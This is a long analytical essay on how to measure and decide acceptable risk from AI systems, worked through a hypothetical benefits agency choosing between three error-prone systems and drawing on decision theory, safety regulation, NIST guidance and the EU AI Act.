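System A refuses 200 people whatever happens, so its value stays at −200. For an official with this attitude, B is twice as bad as A. If she tolerates a loss of up to 250, A passes and B fails. No tolerance would give that result if she used expected harm. An official who likes gambles and uses r(p) = √p would count B as a loss of only 100.

The function r(p) = p² gives a rare disaster only about double weight, however rare it is. A small chance p of losing N people's payments counts as about 2pN instead of pN. Giving it ten times its weight would require r(p) = p¹⁰.

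In Buchak's theory the attitude to risk belongs to the person making the choice, which suits a choice of career. The benefits agency is choosing for 200,000 claimants, some cautious and some not, and they can't each have their own r. (The result also depends on applying r to the total number of refusals. Each single claimant faces the same 1 in 1,000 chance under both systems, so applying r to claimants one at a time gives a tie again.)

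### The case for expected utility

Defenders of the standard theory start from a few rules, or axioms, for consistent preferences, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. One axiom says that preferences should not form a cycle. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink she started with. Another, called independence, says that if you prefer tea to coffee, you should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water, since the water is the same in both. Anyone who follows all the axioms chooses as if she had given each outcome a utility and were maximising expected utility.

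The axioms don't fix those utilities, so they allow a good deal of caution. Suppose an official thinks that refusing 200,000 people is 2,000 times as bad as refusing 200, because charities and courts would be overwhelmed. For her, a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing 200,000 is then twice as bad as certainly refusing 200. She therefore ranks A above B, as Buchak's cautious official does, without breaking any axiom.

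Expected harm is the special case of expected utility in which every extra victim counts the same and benefits don't count at all. The axioms of expected utility are often the best argument for multiplying probabilities by some measure of value, but they don't support using the number of victims as that measure.

Whether utilities can capture every reasonable form of caution is still in dispute. The best-known test is the Allais paradox, which Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, describes as a draw from the numbers 1 to 100. With the usual prizes, people first choose between two options:

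- $1 million for certain
- $5 million on ten of the numbers, $1 million on 89 of them, and nothing on the last one

In one well-known pair of choices, a number is drawn at random from 100. People first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million on ten numbers, $1 million on 89 and nothing on the remaining one. Most take the certain million. They then choose between $1 million on eleven of the numbers and $5 million on ten of those eleven, with nothing on the rest. This time most choose the $5 million. In both cases, choosing the $5 million gamble means giving up $1 million on eleven numbers to get $5 million on ten of them and nothing on the eleventh. The other 89 numbers pay the same whichever option is chosen. If each outcome's utility is multiplied by its likelihood, no set of utilities can make this trade bad in the first case and good in the second.

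Ahmed notes that what most people do may be irrelevant to a theory of what they should do. Buchak thinks the majority is reasonable. In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2012) she objects that expected utility doesn't let people care about overall features of a gamble, such as its worst result. Her axioms are weaker than the standard ones, so a defender of expected utility has to show that the standard axioms' extra requirement is a matter of rationality, not taste.

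Pettigrew (2020) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that the standard theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. One way to attempt this is to describe the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than just winning nothing, so the two can have different utilities. This saves the axioms, but a theorist who can freely redescribe outcomes may never find a preference that violates them.

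Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin as evidence on the other side. The theorem concerns a person who, however rich or poor she is, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Rabin proved that if the way she values money fully explains this, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount at all. Few people are that timid, so something besides how they value money seems to make them cautious about small bets.

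The two theories differ less for the agency than this debate suggests. Its official can say that the disaster is worse than the number of people affected implies, or that she gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Either way, she needs a number that testing the software can't provide.

### Outside the casino

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has broader objections to expected value. In *From the Casino to the Jungle* (2009) he describes the "tuxedo fallacy", the mistake of treating every decision as if it were made at a roulette table. A gambler knows the possible results and their odds, but someone walking into a jungle doesn't know which animals and diseases are in there, let alone how likely each is to kill her. Most decisions about new technology are more like the jungle, and a calculation that would be sensible at the roulette table can give false confidence about them.

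He also objects to adding up harms and benefits as if they all belonged to one person. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) he argues that we may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. On this view, low expected harm would not be enough to justify System A or System B. The agency would also have to show what claimants gain, such as faster payments, by bearing the chance of a wrongful refusal, and savings that go to other people would not count.

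Jessica Hullman, in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), answers weaker criticisms than Hansson's, and her answers show which of his are hard to dismiss. Some critics complain that people don't actually maximise expected utility. She replies that the theory is a benchmark for consistent choice, so it isn't refuted when people fall short of it. Others say nobody can agree on the utilities, and she suggests trying several to see how the decision changes. She also points out that people who reject formal methods usually still call some decisions better than others, but without saying what they are trying to achieve.

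These are good replies, and they answer part of Hansson's first objection, since the agency can also try several probabilities. They don't help with a danger that nobody has thought of. They also don't answer his second objection, because he does say what he wants a decision to achieve, and it isn't the largest total.

### When nobody knows the odds

An official who distrusts the probabilities can choose without them. Under the *maximin* rule, she compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. System A's worst outcome is 200 refusals and System B's is 200,000, so she picks A. Maximin is the extreme case of Buchak's theory, in which r gives no weight to any improvement that is not certain.

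John Harsanyi objected to maximin in 1975 with the example of a man in New York who can have a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but must fly to Chicago to take it. Because the plane might crash, under maximin he should stay in New York. Similarly, if the agency's engineers reduced the chance of System B's disaster to one in a billion, the agency should still choose A under maximin, and 200 people a year would go without their money to prevent something that would almost certainly never happen.

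In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner tries to keep what is sensible in maximin by limiting when people may use it. Borrowing from Rawls, he says they may use it only when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives with unacceptable outcomes. He adds that they should consider only realistic threats. The choice between A and B fails the first two conditions, because the agency knows the probability and sparing 200 people a year is not a small gain. A choice about a new technology that could cause a catastrophe might meet all four.

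Someone applying the principle still has to decide what counts as realistic and unacceptable. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein objects that stronger versions of precaution rule out every option, including doing nothing. They would rule out the agency going back to caseworkers, for example, because the caseworkers might all go on strike in the week payments are due.

Other rules cover cases where people know something about the odds but not enough to give one number. Suppose the engineers will say only that System B's chance of disaster is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year. Its expected harm is then between 20 and 2,000 people. A cautious official uses the worst figure, 2,000, and chooses A, while an optimist uses the best, 20, and chooses B. An official who averages the two figures will choose A if she gives the worst one more than one-eleventh of the weight.

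If the staff instead gave every possibility an equal chance, the result would depend on how they listed the possibilities, so this method is less neutral than it sounds. With two possibilities, "disaster" and "no disaster", System B would have a 50 per cent chance of failing this year. If they listed three types of disaster instead of one, it would have a 75 per cent chance.

### How easily could it happen?

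Some philosophers would replace probability with another measure. Duncan Pritchard's *modal* account measures a risk by how much would have to change for the bad event to occur. Suppose two versions of System B each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. In one, a single mistyped character in the weekly update would stop everyone's payments, while in the other it would take a flood, a power cut and the failure of two backup systems. For Pritchard, the first version is riskier because less would have to change for the disaster to occur.

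On the *normic* account of Philip Ebert, Martin Smith and Ian Durbach, a risk is larger the more normal it would be for the event to happen. An event is abnormal if it would need a special explanation, as when a bus takes twice as long as usual because of a breakdown. System A refuses 200 people in a normal year, so its refusals need no special explanation, whereas System B's disaster would. A's failures are therefore riskier on this account, even before anyone considers their severity.

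*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* argues that neither account is fit for making decisions. Both require more knowledge than probability does, because an analyst has to rank possibilities by how close or how normal they are. If two disasters are equally probable and equally severe, both accounts also treat the more remote one as the smaller risk, and would still do so if it were slightly worse. Someone who kept choosing on this basis would make the world worse over time.

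That argument seems strong to me. The same paper also objects that the modal account would make an AI catastrophe a low risk, because any radical change is remote by definition. I find this less convincing, because Pritchard measures how much has to change for an event to happen, not how different the world would be afterwards. A nuclear war, for example, would change the world radically, but one misread radar screen might be enough to start it.

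Ebert and his colleagues don't claim that the normic account serves every purpose. Both accounts may be most useful as descriptions of what people mean when they call something risky. An engineer who says "only 1 in 1,000" and a claimant who says "one typing error and we all lose our money" can both be right about the same system.

### Rights when nothing is certain

The agency could treat claimants' rights as fixed limits instead of weighing harms. For example, it might rule out reading private messages. This approach is simple to apply when an act would definitely violate a right, but much harder when the act only might violate one.

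Barrington (2023) faces this problem in *Absolutist AI*, which argues that developers should train AI systems never to do certain things, such as killing people, whatever the benefit. A rule that covers only acts certain to kill would permit enormous risks, but one that covers every act with any chance of killing would forbid even driving to the supermarket. The agency has the same problem. Caseworkers make mistakes too, so a ban on any chance of a wrongful refusal would stop it from processing any claims.

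One solution is to ignore very small probabilities. Barrington objects that a tiny chance of killing one person would then count the same as an equal chance of killing a billion. He proposes rounding the expected number of violations instead. That number rounds to zero for a trip to the supermarket, but might not for the same chance of killing a billion people.

How coarsely to round is then an important choice, much like setting a risk tolerance. Each decision System A makes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wronging somebody, which rounds to zero, but 200,000 such decisions wrong 200 people. Barrington suggests rounding more finely when someone has already taken similar risks. This would help, but the suggestion doesn't specify how finely. If the agency rounds a year's violations to the nearest thousand, System A counts as violating nobody's rights, but if the agency rounds to the nearest hundred,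 System A counts as violating the rights of 200 people.

Rounding small probabilities to zero can also require someone to do what would be wrong whichever way the facts turned out. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If he knew the bullet was in the first chamber, his duty would forbid him to fire, because firing would kill her, even though it would also save many other people. If he knew it was in any other chamber, he would have no reason to fire, because firing would only frighten her. But he doesn't know, and if a 1 per cent chance of killing rounds to zero, he should fire, because he might save many lives. Barrington denies that this makes such an agent irrational, but a defender of expected utility would count it as a serious fault.

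### Trying several rules

Hullman's advice to try several utilities also applies to rules. The agency can compare A and B under each rule and see whether its choice changes.

| Rule | Worse system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | neither | 200 against 200 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | B | 400 against 200 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = √p | A | 200 against 100 |
| Expected utility, with refusing everyone 2,000 times as bad as refusing 200 | B | twice as bad as A |
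| Maximin | B | 200,000 against 200 |

Sometimes the choice of rule makes no difference. A system that wrongly refused 300 people every year would be worse than System A under all five rules, so the agency could reject it without settling these arguments. The choice between A and B does depend on the rule. An official who replaces B with A chooses to wrongly refuse 200 people every year to avoid a disaster that will probably not happen in her lifetime, while one who keeps B accepts a small risk to everybody's income. Reasonable people disagree about which of them is right, and an agency that multiplies likelihood by impact is assuming that the choice doesn't matter.

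## What do measures of risk to the individual miss?

Systems A and C both wrongly refuse 200 people every year, so any decision rule based only on totals, however cautious, ranks them equally. An official who objects to System C has to ask who those people are. Individual risk is the chance that a system harms a given person, but its average is 1 in 1,000 under all three systems. That average doesn't show how unequal people's risks are or whether the harms arrive together.

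### Two measures instead of one

Safety regulators deal with this by measuring both individual and societal risk. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives guideline limits for the risk of death that work may impose on any one person. The limits are 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for the public. HSE has a separate guideline for societal risk, which includes the chance of harming many people at once. It considers the risk intolerable if a major industrial site has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people.

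An example in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of a Dutch engineering textbook, shows why one limit isn't enough. A car has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, it can expect one death a century. If it sells 10 million, it can expect 100 deaths a year, although the risk from each car hasn't changed.

Engineers usually show societal risk on an FN curve, a graph with a number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly chance of an accident that kills N or more people on the vertical axis. The benefits agency could draw the same kind of curve for wrongful refusals, and also cap the risk to the most exposed claimant.

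| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Highest individual risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Yearly chance of refusing 1,000 people or more | none | 1 in 1,000 | none |

Suppose the agency requires that no one face a risk above 1 in 100, and that the chance of refusing 1,000 or more people in a year be at most 1 in 10,000. System C fails the first test, System B fails the second, and System A passes both.

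To apply the first test, the agency has to find the people most at risk. HSE reports that gas accidents killed about 1 in 1,510,000 people a year in Britain in the late 1990s, below the one in a million it regards as broadly acceptable. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks, and their tenants, who were often young, faced a greater risk. Because HSE knew to look at rented homes, it was able to respond with enforcement and publicity despite the low average. If nobody at the agency thinks to sort claimants by the characteristic that System C reacts to, the highest individual risk in its records will be 1 in 1,000.

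The second test involves a further judgement, about how quickly the permitted chance should fall as the disaster gets bigger. TU Delft gives the usual formula for a limit line, where K sets its height and *a* its slope:

permitted yearly chance of N or more deaths = K / N^*a*

If HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths is extended to 500 deaths, it becomes 1 in 50,000 with a slope of 1 and 1 in 500,000 with a slope of 2. TU Delft calls a slope of 1 risk neutral and a slope of 2 risk averse, and describes a Dutch criterion for industrial sites that has a slope of 2. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn but once used by inspectors of British chemical sites, assumed a slope of 1.

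On a line with a slope of 1, Systems A and B tie again, since K must be at least 200 for each. With a slope of 2, K must be at least 40,000 for A and 40 million for B. An agency that adopts the curve therefore still has to decide how much worse a disaster is than the same number of scattered harms, and it expresses that decision in the slope it chooses.

### Equal risks or fewer disasters

An agency might want everyone's risk to be equal and also to avoid disasters. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that these two preferences conflict under certain assumptions.

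Suppose, for example, that a factory has two neighbours and can operate in one of two ways. Under the first, one neighbour has a 40 per cent chance of dying and the other has none. Under the second, each has an independent 20 per cent chance of dying.

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal risks (40% and 0%) | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Equal risks (20% each) | 64% | 32% | 4% |

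The expected number of deaths is 0.4 either way. Making the risks equal has raised the chance that nobody dies, but also the chance that both do.

The general result takes one line of algebra. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two risks, and let u₀, u₁ and u₂ be the values that a planner gives to no deaths, one death and two. The expected value is:

u₀ + (p₁ + p₂) × (u₁ − u₀) + p₁p₂ × (u₀ + u₂ − 2u₁)

If the planner evens out the risks while keeping their sum the same, only the last term changes, because p₁p₂ gets larger. So she prefers equal risks only if u₀ + u₂ is greater than 2u₁. She would then choose a 50-50 gamble between no deaths and two deaths over one certain death, whereas someone averse to catastrophes would choose the certain death.

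The proof assumes that the planner cares only about how many people die, and that the risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, argue that assuming independence limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes, in which a single cause usually kills many people. They extend the result to linked risks.

The benefits example suggests that links between errors matter far more than how equally the risk is shared. Suppose a system's errors are independent and it averages 200 refusals a year. If all 200,000 claimants share the risk equally, the yearly total has a standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical year is from the average) of about 14.1. If 2,000 people bear the whole risk, it is about 13.4. The conflict that Keeney found therefore amounts to less than one refusal here. Under System B, where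 one fault stops every payment, the standard deviation is about 6,300. System A avoids the conflict altogether, because it gives everyone the same risk and still refuses exactly 200 people each year.

### Before and after the coin lands

The assumption that only the number of deaths matters is also open to dispute. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to John Harsanyi's proposal that society should maximise the sum of people's expected utilities. Suppose one of two people must suffer a harm that would be equally bad for either. The sum is the same whether an official tosses a coin or picks one of them. Most people think the coin is fairer, because it gives both a chance of avoiding the harm.

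Diamond's point partly explains what is wrong with System C. Suppose the agency can't remove the fault but can move it, so that each year the system picks one of 100 equal-sized communities at random and wrongly refuses 200 of its 2,000 members. Every claimant's risk is now 1 in 1,000, and nobody can complain that the agency has singled out their community. But every year, some community still has 200 wrongful refusals.

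Philosophers and economists disagree about whether to judge such cases before the outcome is known (*ex ante*) or afterwards (*ex post*). If we judge beforehand, by how equal people's chances are, Systems A and B tie and System C is worse. If we judge afterwards, by how equal people's results are, System B does best because its claimants all get the same result, whatever it is, while A and C both leave 200 people worse off than the other claimants. Someone who mainly wants to avoid disasters would rank B last.

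Sharing a fate can be good or bad. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, contrast two examples. The US president and vice-president fly separately so that one crash can't kill both. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a family of four should fly together if they must choose between sharing one aircraft and taking four separate ones, and one of the four is defective. Each person's chance of survival is the same either way, but flying together makes them much less likely to leave anyone behind to grieve.

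Judging afterwards can favour a system that is riskier for every claimant. Suppose the chance of System B's disaster rises to 1.1 in 1,000. Every claimant is now safer under System A, yet an official who cares enough about equal results would still choose B. Economists call this a violation of the Pareto principle, and Rheinberger and Treich mention it as a drawback of the *ex post* approach. The economist Marc Fleurbaey replies that each claimant prefers A only because she doesn't know whether she will be among the 200, whereas the official knows that 200 people will lose.

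Keeney and Robert Winkler tried to respect both views in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985) by putting equal chances, equal results and the number of deaths into one model. A planner can then value the coin toss for its own sake, but she has to decide how many extra deaths to accept for a fairer process.

Public opinion differs from what some regulators assumed, though it doesn't settle the matter. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. In 13, people preferred the option with the greater chance of many deaths together. In three they preferred to avoid it, and the other three were mixed. When researchers asked 222 people about the London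 Underground, 67 per cent thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20 per cent thought the single accident was worse.

One reason may be that people dislike condemning anyone to certain death. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton and colleagues, 1982) compared the certain loss of one unidentified person with a small independent risk for everyone, and 100 of 118 people accepted the certain death. In a later replication, however, 42 of 53 preferred to share the risk. People in another study said that officials should answer for many small accidents, but that a rare large one was more like bad luck. This reason for favouring System B is worrying because it rewards officials for arranging harm so that it looks like nobody's fault.

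These answers are hypothetical, and most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. The answers also depend on wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72 per cent chose the safe programme when the results were described as lives saved, and 78 per cent chose the gamble when the same results were described as deaths. The slope of an FN line would be hard to estimate from data like these.

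### One choice or a hundred

Whether a gamble seems reasonable can also depend on how many times someone will take it. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma thinks this creates a special difficulty for AI, because an AI system often makes decisions on someone's behalf and it isn't always clear whose. She calls this uncertainty the *moral proxy problem*. The system might stand in for the individual user or employee who would otherwise have made the decision, or for a designer or regulator who settles thousands of such decisions at once.

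In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre must send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. Going to the second saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would send the team to the first, and Thoma thinks they would be neither irrational nor immoral.

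Suppose a designer has to choose one policy for 100 such cases. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always choosing the gamble saves 150 on average. If the cases are independent, the chance that always gambling saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5 per cent. For the designer, insisting on the certain rescue seems far too cautious. So the designer has good reason to program every rescue centre to take a gamble that its coordinator might reasonably refuse.

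A hundred cases are enough here only because the gamble is much better on average. Thoma also considers a version with a 34 per cent chance of saving three people. Over 100 cases, this gamble would save 102 people on average, but it would have about a 46 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. The chance of saving fewer than one person per case would fall to 1 per cent only after about 27,000 cases.

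Independence matters even more, and copies of one AI system may not fail independently. Suppose the 50 per cent reflects doubt about a single piece of software that will either guide every risky rescue correctly or ruin them all. Always choosing the gamble then has a 50 per cent chance of saving 300 people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. Repetition no longer makes the result safer, and the designer has the same reason for caution as the coordinator. The benefits agency is in this position with System B, whose 200,000 decisions all depend on one fault.

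Thoma's examples assume independence, and where it holds she finds serious drawbacks whether systems act for individual users or for designers and regulators. If systems act for users, designers should allow for users' different attitudes to risk, perhaps with a setting that each user can change. This respects reasonable disagreement, which is one way of being neutral between people's values, but it will almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. If systems act for designers or regulators, fewer people die, but a company or a government makes choices that many separate people used to make for themselves. Users may also have to live with the memory of an accident in which their machine took a risk they would have refused.

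Developers usually design a system to maximise the expected value of its goals, which leaves no room for the kind of caution Lara Buchak defends. Thoma argues that in doing so they tacitly choose the designer's point of view. A team could make that choice without discussing it, by following a standard textbook.

The people in the accidents have a different point of view from both of these. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four people the team might save has a 25 per cent chance of rescue under the cautious policy and a 37.5 per cent chance under the gamble. She would want the gamble even if the team faced the choice only once, but someone who already knows she is at the first accident would want the cautious policy. In the benefits example, the people at risk are the claimants, and the agency could let some of them choose between a quick decision from the software and a slower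 one from a caseworker.

### The same people each time

Risk assessments usually cover one system at a time. NIST recommends clear guidelines for assessing the trustworthiness of "each AI system an organization develops or deploys". This is sensible for an organisation, but each person deals with many organisations, and separate assessments can miss the combined effect of their systems on that person.

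Suppose three employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the same 1,000 good applicants. If the programs' errors are independent, about one applicant will be rejected by all three employers, but if the errors are identical, 100 will. In both cases, each employer's error rate is 10 per cent, as is an applicant's average risk from each system.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups and colleagues looked for this pattern in commercial AI services. They used an existing collection of about 1.7 million predictions, which competing companies' services had made on the same inputs from 11 datasets of text, images and speech. The services tended to fail on the same inputs, so every service was wrong for some people. When one service improved, the improvement mostly helped people whom a competitor already classified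 correctly. In a separate test on images of skin conditions, the researchers found racial disparities in whom every model misclassified, but did not find these disparities in doctors' judgements.

The systems in that study are now several generations old, but better models haven't removed the problem. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. (Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.) The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. An employer who switches supplier to get a second opinion may therefore get the same wrong answer.

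Similar systems aren't always worse, though. Suppose the three employers could either keep different programs, each of which independently wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good applicants, or all adopt one that wrongly rejects 5 per cent. If 1,000 good applicants apply to all three, the different programs produce 600 wrongful rejections, and about eight people lose all three jobs. The shared program produces 150 wrongful rejections, but 50 people lose all three jobs. Anyone choosing between these has to decide how much worse it is to lose every chance than to lose one.

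### Harm to a society

The harms discussed so far all fell on particular people, even when an average hid who they were. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes three kinds of harm from AI: harm to an individual, harm to a collective (a group of individuals), and *societal harm*, which damages an interest of society at large that goes beyond the sum of its members' interests. For example, biased facial recognition may lead the police to arrest an innocent man. It also harms others who share his skin colour. Everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats people equally, so the bias harms even people whom the software always recognises correctly.

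The benefits agency could cause societal harm without refusing a single valid claim. Suppose nobody, including the staff, can find out why its software reaches a decision, but every claimant happens to get the right amount. An FN curve for wrongful refusals would be a flat line at zero. Yet courts and journalists can no longer check whether the agency is following the law, and citizens have lost a protection they may need when the next government changes the software.

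Converting this into individual risk would mean estimating how much more likely each citizen is to suffer from an unlawful decision later, and that estimate would be tiny for any one person and mostly guesswork. Smuha instead looks to environmental law, which faced a similar problem with pollution that harms everyone a little. She recommends public impact assessments, independent monitoring, and rights to obtain information and go to court without proving a personal injury.

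One weakness of this category is that almost any policy someone dislikes can count as harm to society, and people disagree about what society's interests are. A government could call criticism of its leaders a societal harm. Smuha's examples, such as equality and the rule of law, are safer because constitutions already protect them, but an assessor who goes beyond them has to do more to justify her choices.

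### Is the individual the wrong unit?

Some critics object to a more basic assumption, that society is a collection of separate individuals who each carry a quantity of risk. Supporters of *relational* ethics hold that people become who they are through their relations with others. Writers such as Abeba Birhane and Sabelo Mhlambi have developed this criticism in AI ethics. Many of its supporters draw on Ubuntu, an outlook from southern Africa often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through others.

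Suppose the agency's software treats shared addresses and small loans between claimants as signs of fraud. It is accurate and refuses no valid claims, but claimants learn what it looks for and stop taking in relatives and lending each other money. From a relational point of view, the software has damaged the ties between these people. A measure of risk to the individual might miss that damage, because it doesn't belong to any one of them.

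In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, the lawyer Kinfe Yilma (2025) doubts that Ubuntu can guide the design or regulation of AI. He argues that it lacks clear principles, that the concept is too unclear to apply to AI, and that it doesn't represent the whole continent. Writers variously treat Ubuntu as a worldview, a philosophy and a doctrine, and its meaning has changed over time and between places. A developer can't work out what to build from the maxim that a person is a person through others. Even supporters acknowledge that the idea is mainly southern African, and South Africa mentioned it in its interim constitution but left it out of the final one.

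Yilma also read the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's reflects values often linked with Ubuntu, such as solidarity and peace, though it doesn't use the word. He acknowledges that five strategies are a small sample. The omission of these values from the other four may reflect the governments' interest in economic growth more than what their citizens value.

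His case against treating Ubuntu as *the* African ethics of AI is convincing, but it weakens the relational criticism less, because that criticism could be right even if few Africans held it. The charge of vagueness is more serious, but "fairness" and "dignity" are vague too, and regulators have had decades to turn them into tests. Supporters of Ubuntu could start doing the same by writing a question for the agency's form, such as whether the system makes people less willing to help one another.

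There is also a positive case for *moral individualism*, the view that groups matter morally only because of the people in them. The philosopher Thomas Pogge wrote in 1992 that human beings are the ultimate units of concern, and that families, tribes and nations count only indirectly, through their members. One reason for this view is that what is good for a group may be terrible for someone in it. If the agency assesses harm by household, it will count a payment to a husband as a success even if his wife gets none of the money.

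A moral individualist can still care about the families who stopped taking in relatives. She will describe the harm as harm to particular people, such as a cousin without a bed and a neighbour who couldn't borrow the bus fare. Much of her disagreement with relational ethics is about where the harm lies, and both sides could want the same change to the software. They differ more in what they would think to look for. An assessor who starts with a list of claimants and their chances of refusal has no reason to ask about lending between neighbours.

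### What gets measured

Official frameworks often name these larger units. NIST's list of who can suffer harm includes groups, communities and society, and NIST points out that the communities a system harms are not always its direct users. Naming a group helps, but it doesn't measure what happens to the group, and even a measurement may not lead to action. The guidance that HSE withdrew gave inspectors two methods for estimating societal risk, then told them that current policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were purely societal.

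The easiest thing to measure is a system's overall error rate, followed by its error rate for each group in the records. But a group's rate is also an average. Under System C, the minority's risk of 1 in 10 could mean that all 2,000 members face the same chance, or that 400 of them face a 1 in 2 chance and the other 1,600 face none.

Repeated refusal is harder to measure because no single organisation has the data. An auditor would have to link each person's records from employers, banks and public agencies, and many people would regard such a database as harmful in itself. A less intrusive method is to send the same invented applications to every system and count how many every system rejects. This method needs no personal data, but someone would need the authority to make all the organisations take part.

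## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

System A would wrongly deny 200 people a year their payments. It passes if the benefits agency tolerates 250 wrongful refusals a year, but fails if the limit is 150. The agency cannot determine the right limit by measurement, and the officials who choose it will not lose any money themselves.

NIST leaves risk tolerance to the users of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a government adopting the framework therefore has to define its own tolerance, just as a company would. Four members of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the White House, wrote the statement as a working group in September 2023, and it does not represent the full committee. NIST says to stop a system whose risks are unacceptable, but an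 agency that defines "unacceptable" for itself also decides when that instruction applies, and with a high enough tolerance it would never have to stop a system.

Haven and colleagues want civil rights to limit the government's choice. They argue that protecting these rights has been a federal duty since the Civil Rights Act of 1866, and that this duty still binds an agency when it sets a tolerance. The duty would rule out some tolerances, including any that let the agency knowingly keep System C, but it would not help the agency choose between a tolerance of 150 random errors and one of 250.

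NIST's framework stays neutral by not specifying how much risk is acceptable, but an agency that uses it has to decide. The decision usually goes to the organisation that builds or runs the system, and seldom to the people exposed to the risk.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes risk management compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many that affect access to public services. The duty falls on the provider, which is the supplier if the agency buys its software. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the current text, requires the provider to take measures so that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible".

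Article 9 sets no acceptable level of risk and doesn't specify who judges what is acceptable. This will usually be the provider, since it runs the risk management system. The provider must also test the AI system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, but the article gives no figures for these either.

The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Suppose the agency employs so few caseworkers that they approve every refusal the software suggests. The provider could warn the agency about this but can't hire more caseworkers, so some of the risk may fall outside the provider's assessment.

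No provider has had to comply with Article 9 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports that legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

### When to stop reducing risk

The Commission's first draft, from 2021, told providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which sounds stricter than a test that lets them consider cost. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue that this wording hides a value judgement rather than removing it, because a provider can always add one more safeguard and has to decide where to stop.

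Their evidence comes from medical devices, where European law used the same phrase. The international standard for these devices had treated the phrase as similar to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under ALARP, a company may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In 2010 the Commission objected, and ISO later clarified that in Europe makers had to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices then reported being unsure where makers should stop. Some consultants advised their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document.

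A made-up case shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose System A's supplier can halve the number of wrongful refusals for $150,000 a year, and each further halving would cost another $150,000 a year.

| Round of spending | Refusals prevented per year | Refusals left per year | Cost per refusal prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | $1,500 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | $3,000 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | $6,000 |
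| 4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | $12,000 |

If a wrongful refusal costs a claimant $2,000, a supplier using an ordinary cost-benefit test stops after the first round, which leaves 100 refusals. Under ALARP, if "grossly disproportionate" means costing more than five times the harm, the supplier has to pay for three rounds, which leaves 25. "As far as possible" sets no stopping point, and by the tenth round the supplier would be paying about $768,000 for each refusal it prevented. A real supplier would stop long before then, but it would have no reason to record why.

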